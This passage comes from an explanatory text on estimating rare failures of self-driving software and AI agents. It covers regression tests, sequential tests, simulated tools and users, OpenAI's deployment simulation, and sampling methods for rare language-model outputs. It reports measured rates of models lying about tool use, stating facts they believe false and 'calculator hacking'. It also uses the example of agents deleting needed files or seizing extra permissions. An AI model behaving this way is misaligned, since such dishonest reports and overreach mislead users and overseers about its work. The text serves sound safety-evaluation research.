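new rate = old rate + a − b

where a is the rate of failures that only the new version has, and b is the rate of failures that only the old version had. Earlier driving provides evidence about the old rate. Regression tests, which rerun earlier scenarios with the new software, provide evidence about a and b.

Suppose the old version drove 10 million representative miles without a serious failure, which limits its failure rate to 0.3 per million miles. If the new version then completes 100,000 miles of regression reruns without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 30 per million miles, about 100 times the old version's limit.

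Testers can recover more of the old evidence with log replay, by feeding all 10 million recorded miles to both versions and comparing their commands. The old result still applies where the commands are identical, so testers can limit simulation to the stretches where they differ, using a simulator that responds to the new version. If there are only 10,000 such stretches and each is short, this takes far less simulation than rerunning everything.

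This method can't supply evidence that is missing from the recordings. Logs from the summer holidays, for example, would include few school buses. A fix also needs its own regression tests. Waymo's cars now prioritize waiting for a school bus over moving out of another vehicle's way, so testers would need to check that the cars still make room for an ambulance.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus fix had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. The problem therefore persisted, but the fix may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while the inquiry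 began almost a year after it, and the fleet had also grown. Even a rate several times lower could therefore have produced most of the incidents. A fair comparison would use the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the fix.

### Repeated looks at the data

An operator can limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it on a small part of the fleet first. Running the old and new versions in the same places at the same time also makes it fairer to compare them. If school-bus incidents rise in September, comparing the two groups of cars can show whether the cause is the new software or the start of the school year.

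The operator will want to check the results often, but ordinary confidence limits assume a single check at a preset point. Suppose a car is allowed at most one crash per 100,000 miles. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, the car must drive about 300,000 miles with no crashes, 474,000 with one, 630,000 with two or 775,000 with three. Each of these rules, used alone, has a 5% chance of passing a car whose true crash rate is exactly at the limit.

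Suppose the developer plans to drive 300,000 miles but, after a crash, extends the test to 474,000, and if necessary to 630,000 and then 775,000. The car now has four chances to pass, and its probability of passing at some point rises from 5% to about 11%. Further extensions would raise that probability again.

A sequential test allows for repeated checks from the start. In the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the operator chooses an acceptable failure rate r₀ and an unacceptable one r₁. After n encounters with k failures, the score for rare failures is approximately

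score = k ln(r₁/r₀) − n(r₁ − r₀)

The higher the score, the stronger the evidence for the unacceptable rate over the acceptable one. For error rates of about 5% in each direction, the operator halts the release when the score reaches ln 19 (2.94) and expands it when the score falls to −2.94.

For example, suppose the old software wrongly passes a stopped school bus once in 1,000 encounters, and the operator wants to halt any release that does so three times in 1,000. Each failure adds 1.1 to the score, and every 1,000 encounters subtract 2. With no failures, the operator can expand the release after about 1,470 encounters. One failure raises this to about 2,020. Three failures within the first 175 encounters, or four within the first 725, halt the release.

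The operator can check the score after every encounter without raising these error rates, provided nobody changes the limits midway. The calculation also assumes that encounters are independent. If seven cars pass the same stopped bus because of the same fault, counting seven failures would overstate the evidence. The operator could count them as one failure in the test, but should still investigate all seven.

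## Building test environments for AI agents

An AI agent can be tested in stages, much like a self-driving car, from written test questions to trials with a few real customers. Each environment leaves something out. It may lack state (what files, accounts and records contain at a given moment), side effects (what the agent's actions change) or delays (such as a slow server or a colleague who answers the next day).

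| Environment | Missing state | Missing side effects | Missing delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Everything the prompt doesn't mention | All, because nothing carries out the agent's actions | All |
| Simulated tools and users | Whatever the simulating model forgets or gets wrong | All real ones | Slow or failed calls, unless the model invents them |
| Containers with real software | Live data, real accounts, other people's work | Anything outside the container | Network faults, waiting for people |
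| Replay of real traffic | Files and services as they were, unless testers rebuild them | Changes to live systems | Waiting for live services and for the user's next message |
| Internal use | Customers' data and habits | Harm to customers | Few |
| Limited release | The situations of customers outside the trial | Effects that appear only at full scale | Harm that surfaces after the trial |

One way to test an agent that tidies a company's code is to list some files in a fixed prompt and ask which ones to delete, but the agent can't open a file to check. A container with the real files lets it check, but won't reveal that a colleague's unfinished work depended on one of them. Internal use can reveal this, but only by disrupting the colleague's work.

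The table runs roughly from the environments that take the least work to set up, and where an agent can do the least damage, to those with the most of both. Running costs don't follow this order because the agent itself is expensive to run. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of $715 to $935 for one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, with three leading models in June 2026. That is about $1.40 to $1.90 per task. At that price, the 300,000 failure-free tasks needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 would cost $430,000 to $560,000. A cheaper environment hardly lowers this cost, and simulated tools may even raise it, since a second model has to write every tool response.

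### Simulated tools

Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, an early example of simulated tools, in 2023. Because a language model writes the tools' responses, testers can check, without connecting an agent to a bank, whether it would empty the wrong account. *CM2* (2026), a study of how to train agents, credits ToolEmu with showing that such tests can reveal risky behaviour. *CM2* also describes a later 1.5-billion-parameter model that simulates more than 20,000 tools.

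Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately language models predict the results of tool calls in *EnvSimBench*. They ran the real code for 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments and recorded the message each call returned and the changes it made to the stored data. They then gave seven models the data from before each call, the call itself and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the message and the changes.

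| Values changed by the call | Calls | Data correct afterwards, seven models | Data correct, GPT-5.4 | Message correct, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% | 100% | 71% |
| 1–2 | 50 | 22–50% | 40% | 80% |
| 3–6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% | 17.5% | 75% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 4–28% | 26% | 74% |

The models almost always recognised when a call changed nothing. When a call did change data, they got the resulting data completely right only 10–23% of the time. They did no worse on the largest changes than on medium ones, partly because some of the calls that made the largest changes repeat one simple change many times.

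A simulated tool can return the right message but record the wrong data. When a call changed three or more values, four of the seven models returned exactly the right message in 50–64% of the cases where they got the data wrong. For example, if the coding agent deletes a folder that the company's website needs, the simulated tool might correctly report the deletion but not record that the website has stopped working. A later check would then pass, and the test would miss the failure.

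The low scores are partly due to strict marking. One wrong value out of seven counts as a failure, and no model can predict a timestamp that the code takes from the clock. The models also ran without extended reasoning, and newer ones may do better. But Liu and colleagues supplied the correct data before every call, whereas in a real test the simulator has to keep track of its own earlier changes. A simulator that handles 99% of calls correctly has only a 37% chance of handling 100 calls in a row without a mistake.

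Simulated tools can also be ordinary programs, which are better than language models at keeping records. *MCP-Persona* (2026) builds such programs by observing how the real tools behave. The paper tested 14 simulated tools for Lark, a workplace app, against 50 recorded interactions, half of which had failed. Each test restored the state from before the real call, so any difference from the recording had to come from the simulated tool's logic. A simpler version that relied on documentation alone returned generic error messages instead of the server's specific ones, which could change an agent's response.

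A container can give an agent real files and commands, but not a real payment service or a colleague's inbox, so testers often have to simulate those.

### Simulated customers at Nubank

Testers can simulate the user too. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank does this for the chat agents that help its Brazilian customers with card deliveries and other card problems. A simulator called Snowglobe generates customers with different aims and ways of writing, and each one reacts to the agent's replies. Snowglobe also intercepts the agent's tool calls and returns made-up results that are consistent within a conversation. Nubank compares each new version of an agent with the current one on the same mix of simulated cases. Only a version that meets a criterion set beforehand goes on to a trial with real customers.

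The simulation deliberately stops at the tool boundary. Some read-only tools, such as a help database, may stay live, but the bank's systems never receive a request to change anything. The tests can therefore show whether the agent orders a replacement card at the right moment, but not whether the card system takes 30 seconds to answer, sends two cards or saves the wrong address.

To check the simulator, the researchers compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions already in use. The simulator correctly identified the best and worst versions, and its average failure scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones. This is weak evidence, because with only four versions, a correlation this high would turn up about one time in eight even if the two sets of scores were unrelated. The simulator also overstated the worst version's failure score as 0.56,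 compared with 0.44 in real conversations. Its customers were far too talkative, with 15% writing at least 200 words in a conversation, compared with 0.1% of real customers.

Nubank mainly needs to know which version is better, and that requires less accuracy than estimating a failure rate. In one round, it tested 29 configurations of openly available models in over 16,000 simulated conversations. It chose Qwen3.5, which failed the information retrieval criterion 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the model in use, so the team revised the model's instructions before the live trial. In that trial, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change measurably.

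These results are encouraging, although two authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe. The live trials included only versions that had passed the simulation, so they can't show how many good versions it rejected. A limited release can also miss rare harm. Even if none of the 8,400 sessions in the Qwen trial went seriously wrong, the rate of serious failures could still be 36 per 100,000 sessions.

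### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A developer whose product is already in use can start from real conversations instead of inventing customers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
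3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any to the list of known ones.
5. Fix a grading procedure for each kind. The share of responses that it marks as misbehaviour is the forecast.
6. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results.

Deployment simulation resembles log replay for vehicles, where a recorded car can't react when the new software brakes. It avoids this problem by ending the test after one response, before the recorded user would have to react. The conversations also occur in realistic proportions, so testers don't have to model how often each kind occurs. The new model rarely recognises them as tests.

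The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, among others. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 for harmful content such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing search results. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading.

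For nine of the content categories, OpenAI already had a set of fixed prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the fixed prompts. Three of the fixed prompts' six errors involved extremist content, where they gave no prediction because no model had failed on any of them.

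The advantage is smaller across all the changes, with 20 correct predictions out of 27 compared with 16. This overall result matters because nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot.

### Forecasting the rates

Predicting the actual rates proved harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | Rate with the previous model | Forecast | Real rate |
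|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as though it had searched for information. The forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming the same rate as before would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

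Deployment simulation gave better forecasts than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. The average depended heavily on two common categories that nearly cancelled out, because the forecast for lying about tools was excellent and the one for false statements was much worse than assuming no change.

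OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of misbehaviour rates were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the models. The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, but mostly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation with the real rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

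The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts in March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set in April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. Only the second set was significantly better than rates estimated from the fixed prompts.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the test environment differs from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on the openings of real conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. For each category,

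forecast / real rate = (forecast / B) × (B / real rate)

where B is the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations. The first factor measures the error from using old conversations, and the second measures the error from the environment. The two can partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the large errors. Without the errors it introduced, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the test software and the real product's software, which they have since fixed. Like the bias of a driving simulator, this error would have remained even if they had replayed more conversations. A developer can check for this kind of error before a release by replaying the current model's own conversations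 and comparing the simulated rates with the real ones.

Using old conversations caused fairly little error here, but a major new feature could change how people use a model far more than the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 did. Replay also misses behaviour too rare to appear in the sample, which for OpenAI means anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

Outside auditors have no access to OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers also tested WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat estimates were accurate enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones, but they identified the better of two models only 64% of the time.

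### Replaying the work of a coding agent

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it writes to the user again, so testing even one turn requires an environment that responds to those calls. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore combined replay with simulated tools. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4. The newer GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of each session, while GPT-5.4 played the part of the tools. The tool simulator had four aids:

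- the original session, so that it could repeat the real response to an identical call and reproduce faults such as a lost connection;
- the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands;
- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

The container reduces the problem that *EnvSimBench* identified, because real software computes the new state for many commands, so the language model only has to pass on the result.

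To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 pairs of final turns, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated turn in 11.6% of pairs when the tool simulator had no aids, and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

This doesn't prove that failures are equally common in real and simulated sessions. Suppose the real agent deletes a needed file in 100 of 100,000 sessions, and the simulated agent never does, because the simulated tools never return the confusing error message that leads to the mistake. A judge that identified real sessions by these deletions, and otherwise guessed, would be right 50.05% of the time. Even if a perfect judge chose the simulated turn in 49.5% of pairs, the failure rates could differ by one percentage point, or 1,000 per 100,000. That is more than the total rate of any misbehaviour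 in the ChatGPT study.

In the experiment, the real turns came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI found to misbehave more in most categories. The judge could still hardly tell the real turns from the simulated ones.

Comparing the failure rates directly is a better check. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones, within the margins of error. But the sample included only sessions with a complete copy of the code, and all the users were OpenAI staff. Customers' projects may depend more on services that the simulator can't access.

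### Cheaper stand-ins for the agent or the full run

Since the agent is often the main expense, testers can also save money by using a cheaper one or stopping runs early.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes running many of the tests for a new version on a cheaper model that behaves similarly. Bhardwaj calculates that if a run on the cheaper model costs a tenth as much, total costs fall by a factor of 2.4 at a correlation of 0.8 and 3.7 at a correlation of 0.9. The experiments didn't measure these savings separately. The estimates also look too optimistic, because the standard cost formula for multi-fidelity Monte Carlo, the method the proposal adapts, gives factors of only 1.4 and 1.9 for the same figures.

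The correlation also describes general behaviour, such as which tools the agent uses and how much it writes, so it may not hold for failures. A weaker model could use the same tools as a stronger one but never attempt the ambitious clean-up in which the stronger model deletes the wrong files.

Bhardwaj measured other savings in experiments with 7,605 runs that cost $227 in total. A sequential test of the kind described for software updates needed 22 runs per check instead of 100. The advertised saving of 100% comes from reanalysing stored runs, which costs nothing but can't test a version that hasn't run yet. The agents passed every run in this comparison, so it doesn't show how reliably the cheaper methods would catch a real fall in the success rate.

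Shi and colleagues shorten the runs instead. EarlyEval stops an agent once the outcome is predictable. In one 45-step run, the agent made the correct one-line repair at step 23 and spent the remaining steps testing it. Two small statistical models, one predicting success and the other failure, use signs such as error messages and repeated edits. They were trained on more than 21,000 finished runs by other agents on the same tasks, across three sets of tasks.

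On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs early, predicted their outcomes with 95% accuracy and saved 26% of all steps. The agents' measured success rates changed by 1.1 percentage points on average. On the other two sets of tasks, it saved 13–25% of steps. EarlyEval is accurate enough for comparing versions during development, but Shi and colleagues recommend full runs for final scores.

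Early stopping is much less suitable for safety tests. An agent may repair the fault at step 23, then delete the wrong folder while cleaning up at step 40, after EarlyEval has recorded a success. Training the program to predict harm would require many examples of harmful runs, which a good agent rarely produces. An error of one percentage point is also ten times as large as a harm rate of 0.1%. Testers could let a random sample of the stopped runs continue and use the results to correct the predictions, as they do with paired runs of a simulator, but the precision for rare harm would then depend on how many runs they completed in full.

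## Estimating rare failures of language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each token partly at random. The same prompt can therefore produce thousands of harmless answers and then a harmful one. Since 2024, researchers have adapted importance sampling and splitting to measure how often this happens, but so far almost entirely for single answers.

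### Chance in the answer and variation between prompts

Let r(x) be the probability that the model's answer to prompt x is a failure. The overall failure rate is the average of r(x) over all prompts, weighted by how often users send each one.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a needed file in one task in 100,000. Every task might carry that same tiny risk. Or one task in 1,000 might contain an ambiguous instruction that leads to a deletion 1% of the time, while the others are safe. The overall rate is the same, but the tests that would reveal it are different. If a tester draws n prompts at random and takes m answers to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

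variance = V/n + E[r(x)(1 − r(x))]/(nm)

where V is the variance of r(x) between prompts and E is an average over prompts. Taking more answers per prompt reduces only the second term. If the risk lies in one task in 1,000, a tester with 500 prompts has a 61% chance of including no risky task, and then no number of repeated answers will expose the problem. If every task carries the same risk, repeating one prompt works as well as writing new ones.

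Deployment simulation samples one answer from each of many real conversations. It therefore covers both sources of rarity in their natural proportions, but it is only as precise as plain Monte Carlo. The methods below are more efficient, but most address only one source at a time.

### Searching for rare prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had the model always pick its most likely next token, so its output depended only on the prompt. They used tiny models of one, two and four layers, and built prompts from randomly drawn tokens, such as English words or fragments of Python code. They counted it as a failure if the model produced a particular token next. For each model and type of prompt, they chose 256 such tokens, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

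Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and its estimates were checked against reference values from 4.3 billion plain runs. Those runs produce only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event, so the reference values for the rarest events have a relative error of nearly 50%.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. One raises the probability of prompt tokens that make the target more likely, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination. The first method did better on the smaller models, and the second did better on the larger ones.

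A third method works even if none of the sampled prompts produces the target token. It records the model's internal state for many prompts, splits each state into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts. This turns n recorded states into n² artificial ones, some of which would produce the target token. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, but the split only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

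Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by recombination, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a use for methods like recombination, because importance sampling doesn't work if nobody can find a prompt that triggers the failure. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but treating the codes as random makes it easy to work out the probability of that code.

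A search that finds no trigger returns an estimate of zero, which is the most dangerous kind of error in a safety test. Wu and Hilton adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester wouldn't know those probabilities. They propose a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also apply splitting to the model's internal states. When both kinds of error counted about equally, their method beat recombination on two of the three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate.

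### Subset simulation without access to the model

These methods need access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers of commercial models don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, which needs only prompts and answers. It uses subset simulation, the form of splitting that makes small changes to the most dangerous cases found so far.

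Small changes to text are hard to define, so RareTrap generates each prompt from 200 random numbers drawn from a bell curve. A fixed formula based on a small language model's vocabulary converts the numbers into a prompt of about 40 tokens. Changing the numbers slightly gives a related prompt. The probability of each set of numbers is known, so the prompts also have an exact distribution.

The study measures two costly faults, extremely long answers and endless repetition. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 answers exceeded 878 tokens. The next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the final sample reached the target of 20,000. The estimate is therefore

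0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about one prompt in 3,000. It took 3,700 runs. By the formula for independent runs, the relative error is at least 17%, a precision that plain sampling would need about 100,000 runs to match. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts.

Eshra and colleagues stress that none of these figures is a failure rate in real use. The prompts are artificial strings that few users would type, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Sonnet. The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of small model. The estimated rate of severe repetition for Qwen3.8-27B was 5% with one small model and 0.09% with another. The method can compare models on the same artificial prompts, but estimating a failure rate for customers would require a distribution fitted to customers' prompts.

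The researchers compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four settings, and in each one the average of five RareTrap runs agreed with the plain sampling estimate. They did not make this comparison for the commercial models or for much rarer events.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) accounts for both sources of rarity. It estimates r(x) for each prompt in a small test, then uses the riskiest prompts to forecast the highest r(x) in a much larger set.

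Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The forecast assumes that, once n is large enough, −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.001. The values of −ln Q(n) are then 9.2 and 6.9, so the factor is 0.75. Applying it twice more gives 5.2 for n = 10,000 and 3.9 for n = 100,000, and e^(−3.9) is about 0.02. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce a failure about one time in 50, although no prompt in the test came close to that rate.

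The researchers fit the line to the ten highest probabilities. They tested it on prompts asking Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings, some of which used only 100 test prompts, the typical error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was off by a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

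The chance of at least one failure can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 10,000 chance of failure, at least one failure is almost certain. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this total risk. Their forecasts from 1,000 test prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Two simplifications limit these results. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but ignores every other way of giving the same information. The forecasts also depend on future prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts. An attacker who learns from each refusal would change that distribution, as would customers who start using the model for new work.

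### A modified model as the proposal

Estimating r(x) by plain repetition is slow. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling over the answers instead. They create a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often and use it as the proposal distribution. A separate grader model decides whether each answer is harmful. They weight each harmful answer by P/Q, where P is its probability under the original model and Q is its probability under the modified copy. Anyone who can run both models can easily calculate P and Q, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it might write.

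A copy that differs too much from the original writes harmful answers that the original would almost never give, so these answers get tiny weights. The researchers therefore use the cross-entropy method to choose how strongly to modify the model, how much of the original to mix back in, and after how many tokens to switch entirely to the original.

They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain answers. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, where plain sampling would probably find no failures. But at that rate, 10,000 plain answers contain only one failure on average, so the comparison is weak for the rarest failures it covers.

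Small changes of wording greatly changed the estimates. The researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst rephrasing. Plain sampling quickly produced harmful answers from the rephrasings with high estimates. The very low estimates were not confirmed this way, and they could be too low if the importance sampler missed some kinds of failure. Even so, a developer can't judge a model's response to a topic from a single phrasing.

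The researchers then used estimates for 30% of 7,725 rephrasings to accurately predict the worst probabilities among the rest. This test covers both sources of rarity, but it is easier than forecasting for new customers because the split was random and most of the requests probably appeared on both sides.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of much rarer events, but the events are simpler and the models smaller. They train the proposal by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training examples of a very rare failure would be hard to find, so they separate the definition of the failure from the signal that guides the training. For example, if an agent fails by gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the signal might be the probability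 of writing a delete command. Many such commands would be harmless or blocked, and the final estimate would count those as zero.

Producing failures often isn't enough. If s is the share of the proposal's answers that are failures, and D is the variance of their weights divided by the square of their average weight, then

relative error = √((1 − s + D)/(s·n))

When half the answers are failures (s = 50%) and the weights are equal, 128 answers give a relative error of 9%. If the weights are uneven enough that D is 100, the error rises to 125% for the same s. Training therefore also penalises the proposal for departing from the original model at each token, and increases the penalty when the observed weights become too uneven.

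The test events were mostly whether a model would write certain tokens. For a single token, the researchers could get an accurate reference value by running the model normally and adding up the probability it gave the token at each step, whether or not the token appeared. These reference values make the method unnecessary for such events, but they allow a much stricter check of its estimates than most studies manage. The table shows results for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million weights, when 95% of estimates must be within a factor of ten of the true value.

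| Event | Probability | Plain runs | Runs after training | Gain including the cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One given token in 50 (average of ten events) | 10–100 per billion | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| "the", "was" and "connect", in that order, in 10 tokens | 1.25 per million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| The same three, in any order | 3.7 per million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
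| "the", "was" and "and", in that order | 2,590 per million | 1,156 | 96 | None (59 times the cost) |

Training takes tens of thousands of runs, so it is only worthwhile for rare events. The smaller gain for three words in any order suggests that the method also works less well when an event can happen in many ways. Dangerous behaviour can usually happen in far more ways than three words can be arranged.

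Yang and colleagues also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which randomly changes complete answers and tends to keep changes that bring them closer to the target event. Its estimates were accurate for moderately common events, but it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

### Why long answers are harder

As with long simulated drives, the weight is a product of ratios, here one per token. If the ratios are independent and the logarithm of each has a standard deviation of 0.1, each token adds 0.01 to the variance of the log weight. If the log weight follows a bell curve with variance σ², the effective sample size is the actual sample size multiplied by e^(−σ²).

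| Length of answer in tokens | Variance of log weight | Effective share of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 300 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0045% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

At 1,000 tokens, the effective share of the sample is e^(−10), so a million weighted runs are equivalent to about 45 ordinary ones. The standard deviation per token would have to be 0.008 to give an effective sample size of half the runs at 10,000 tokens.

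The tester may not notice the problem. At 1,000 tokens, about one in every 1,300 runs is so heavily weighted that together these runs carry half of the total weight. A test of 500 runs has a two in three chance of including none of them, in which case the weights look much more even than they should.

Mixing in the original model at every token doesn't prevent very large weights either. If each token is drawn from the original model half the time, no single token's ratio can exceed 2, but the weight of a 50-token answer is the product of these ratios and can still reach 2⁵⁰, or about a thousand trillion.

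Handing over to the original model partway through is more effective, because every ratio from that point is exactly 1. Feng and colleagues similarly altered only the critical moments of simulated drives. If the modified model writes only the first 50 tokens, the effective share stays at 61% however long the answer becomes. This suits requests where the opening decides whether the model refuses. It doesn't help with a coding agent that works normally for 5,000 tokens and then deletes the wrong folder, because the modified model stops writing long before the mistake.

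In principle, a proposal could handle outputs of any length, since the ideal one gives every failure the same weight. Yang and colleagues found that their gains held from 10 to 50 tokens, which is encouraging, but a working agent's output is far longer.

### Splitting unfinished answers

Splitting avoids the product of ratios because the original model writes every token. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply it as follows:

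1. Start many answers to the same prompt, all with equal weight.
2. Pause after a set number of tokens and group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure.
3. Copy answers in small, promising groups and drop some from large, ordinary ones, keeping the total weight of each group unchanged.
4. Continue all the answers and repeat until they are finished.
5. Add up the weights of the failures.

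Suppose that 4 of 100 unfinished answers look as if they might end in failure. Each has a weight of 0.01, so their total weight is 0.04. The method replaces them with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0008, and continues each copy independently. If five copies end in failure, they add 0.004 to the estimate.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how the tester groups the answers, but a bad grouping makes it less precise. The researchers tested this with a small story-writing model that, given one of the prompts, writes a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Grouping by the toxicity of the text so far was less efficient than plain sampling, probably because most toxic stories start out harmless. Grouping by the model's internal state early on and by toxicity later matched the precision of plain sampling with about half as many runs.

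The average of 40 such estimates was within 4% of the reference value, but a single estimate from 14,336 samples was typically off by about 160%. The reference value is based on about 13 toxic stories. In the same test, Liu and colleagues ran the method of Angell and colleagues and found that 45% of its samples were toxic, but its estimates varied more than estimates from plain sampling would have.

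Tests on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, covered harmful answers with probabilities of roughly 0.25% to 4%. For the two more common kinds, the five estimates varied at least as much as the formula for plain sampling would give for the same number of answers.

Samples from splitting remain useful when the definition of failure changes. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold so that the event became about seven times as common, the splitting estimates from the old samples were 1–14% off. Two importance sampling methods, whose proposals concentrated on the original event, gave estimates about 60% too low.

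### False alarms set a floor

All these methods count what the grader flags, and graders make mistakes. If p is the true failure rate, a the probability that the grader flags a harmless answer and b the probability that it misses a failure, then

flagged rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a grader raises one false alarm per 1,000 runs and a model fails once in a million. A million runs would produce about 1,000 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 32, and one real failure. The grader would flag almost the same share of runs if the model never failed.

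Subtracting the expected false alarms works only if the tester knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. To measure a rate of one in 1,000 with a standard error of one in a million, the tester needs a billion answers that people have confirmed as harmless. Even that error is as large as the failure rate being estimated. Running the same grader again helps little, because the text still contains whatever caused the first mistake.

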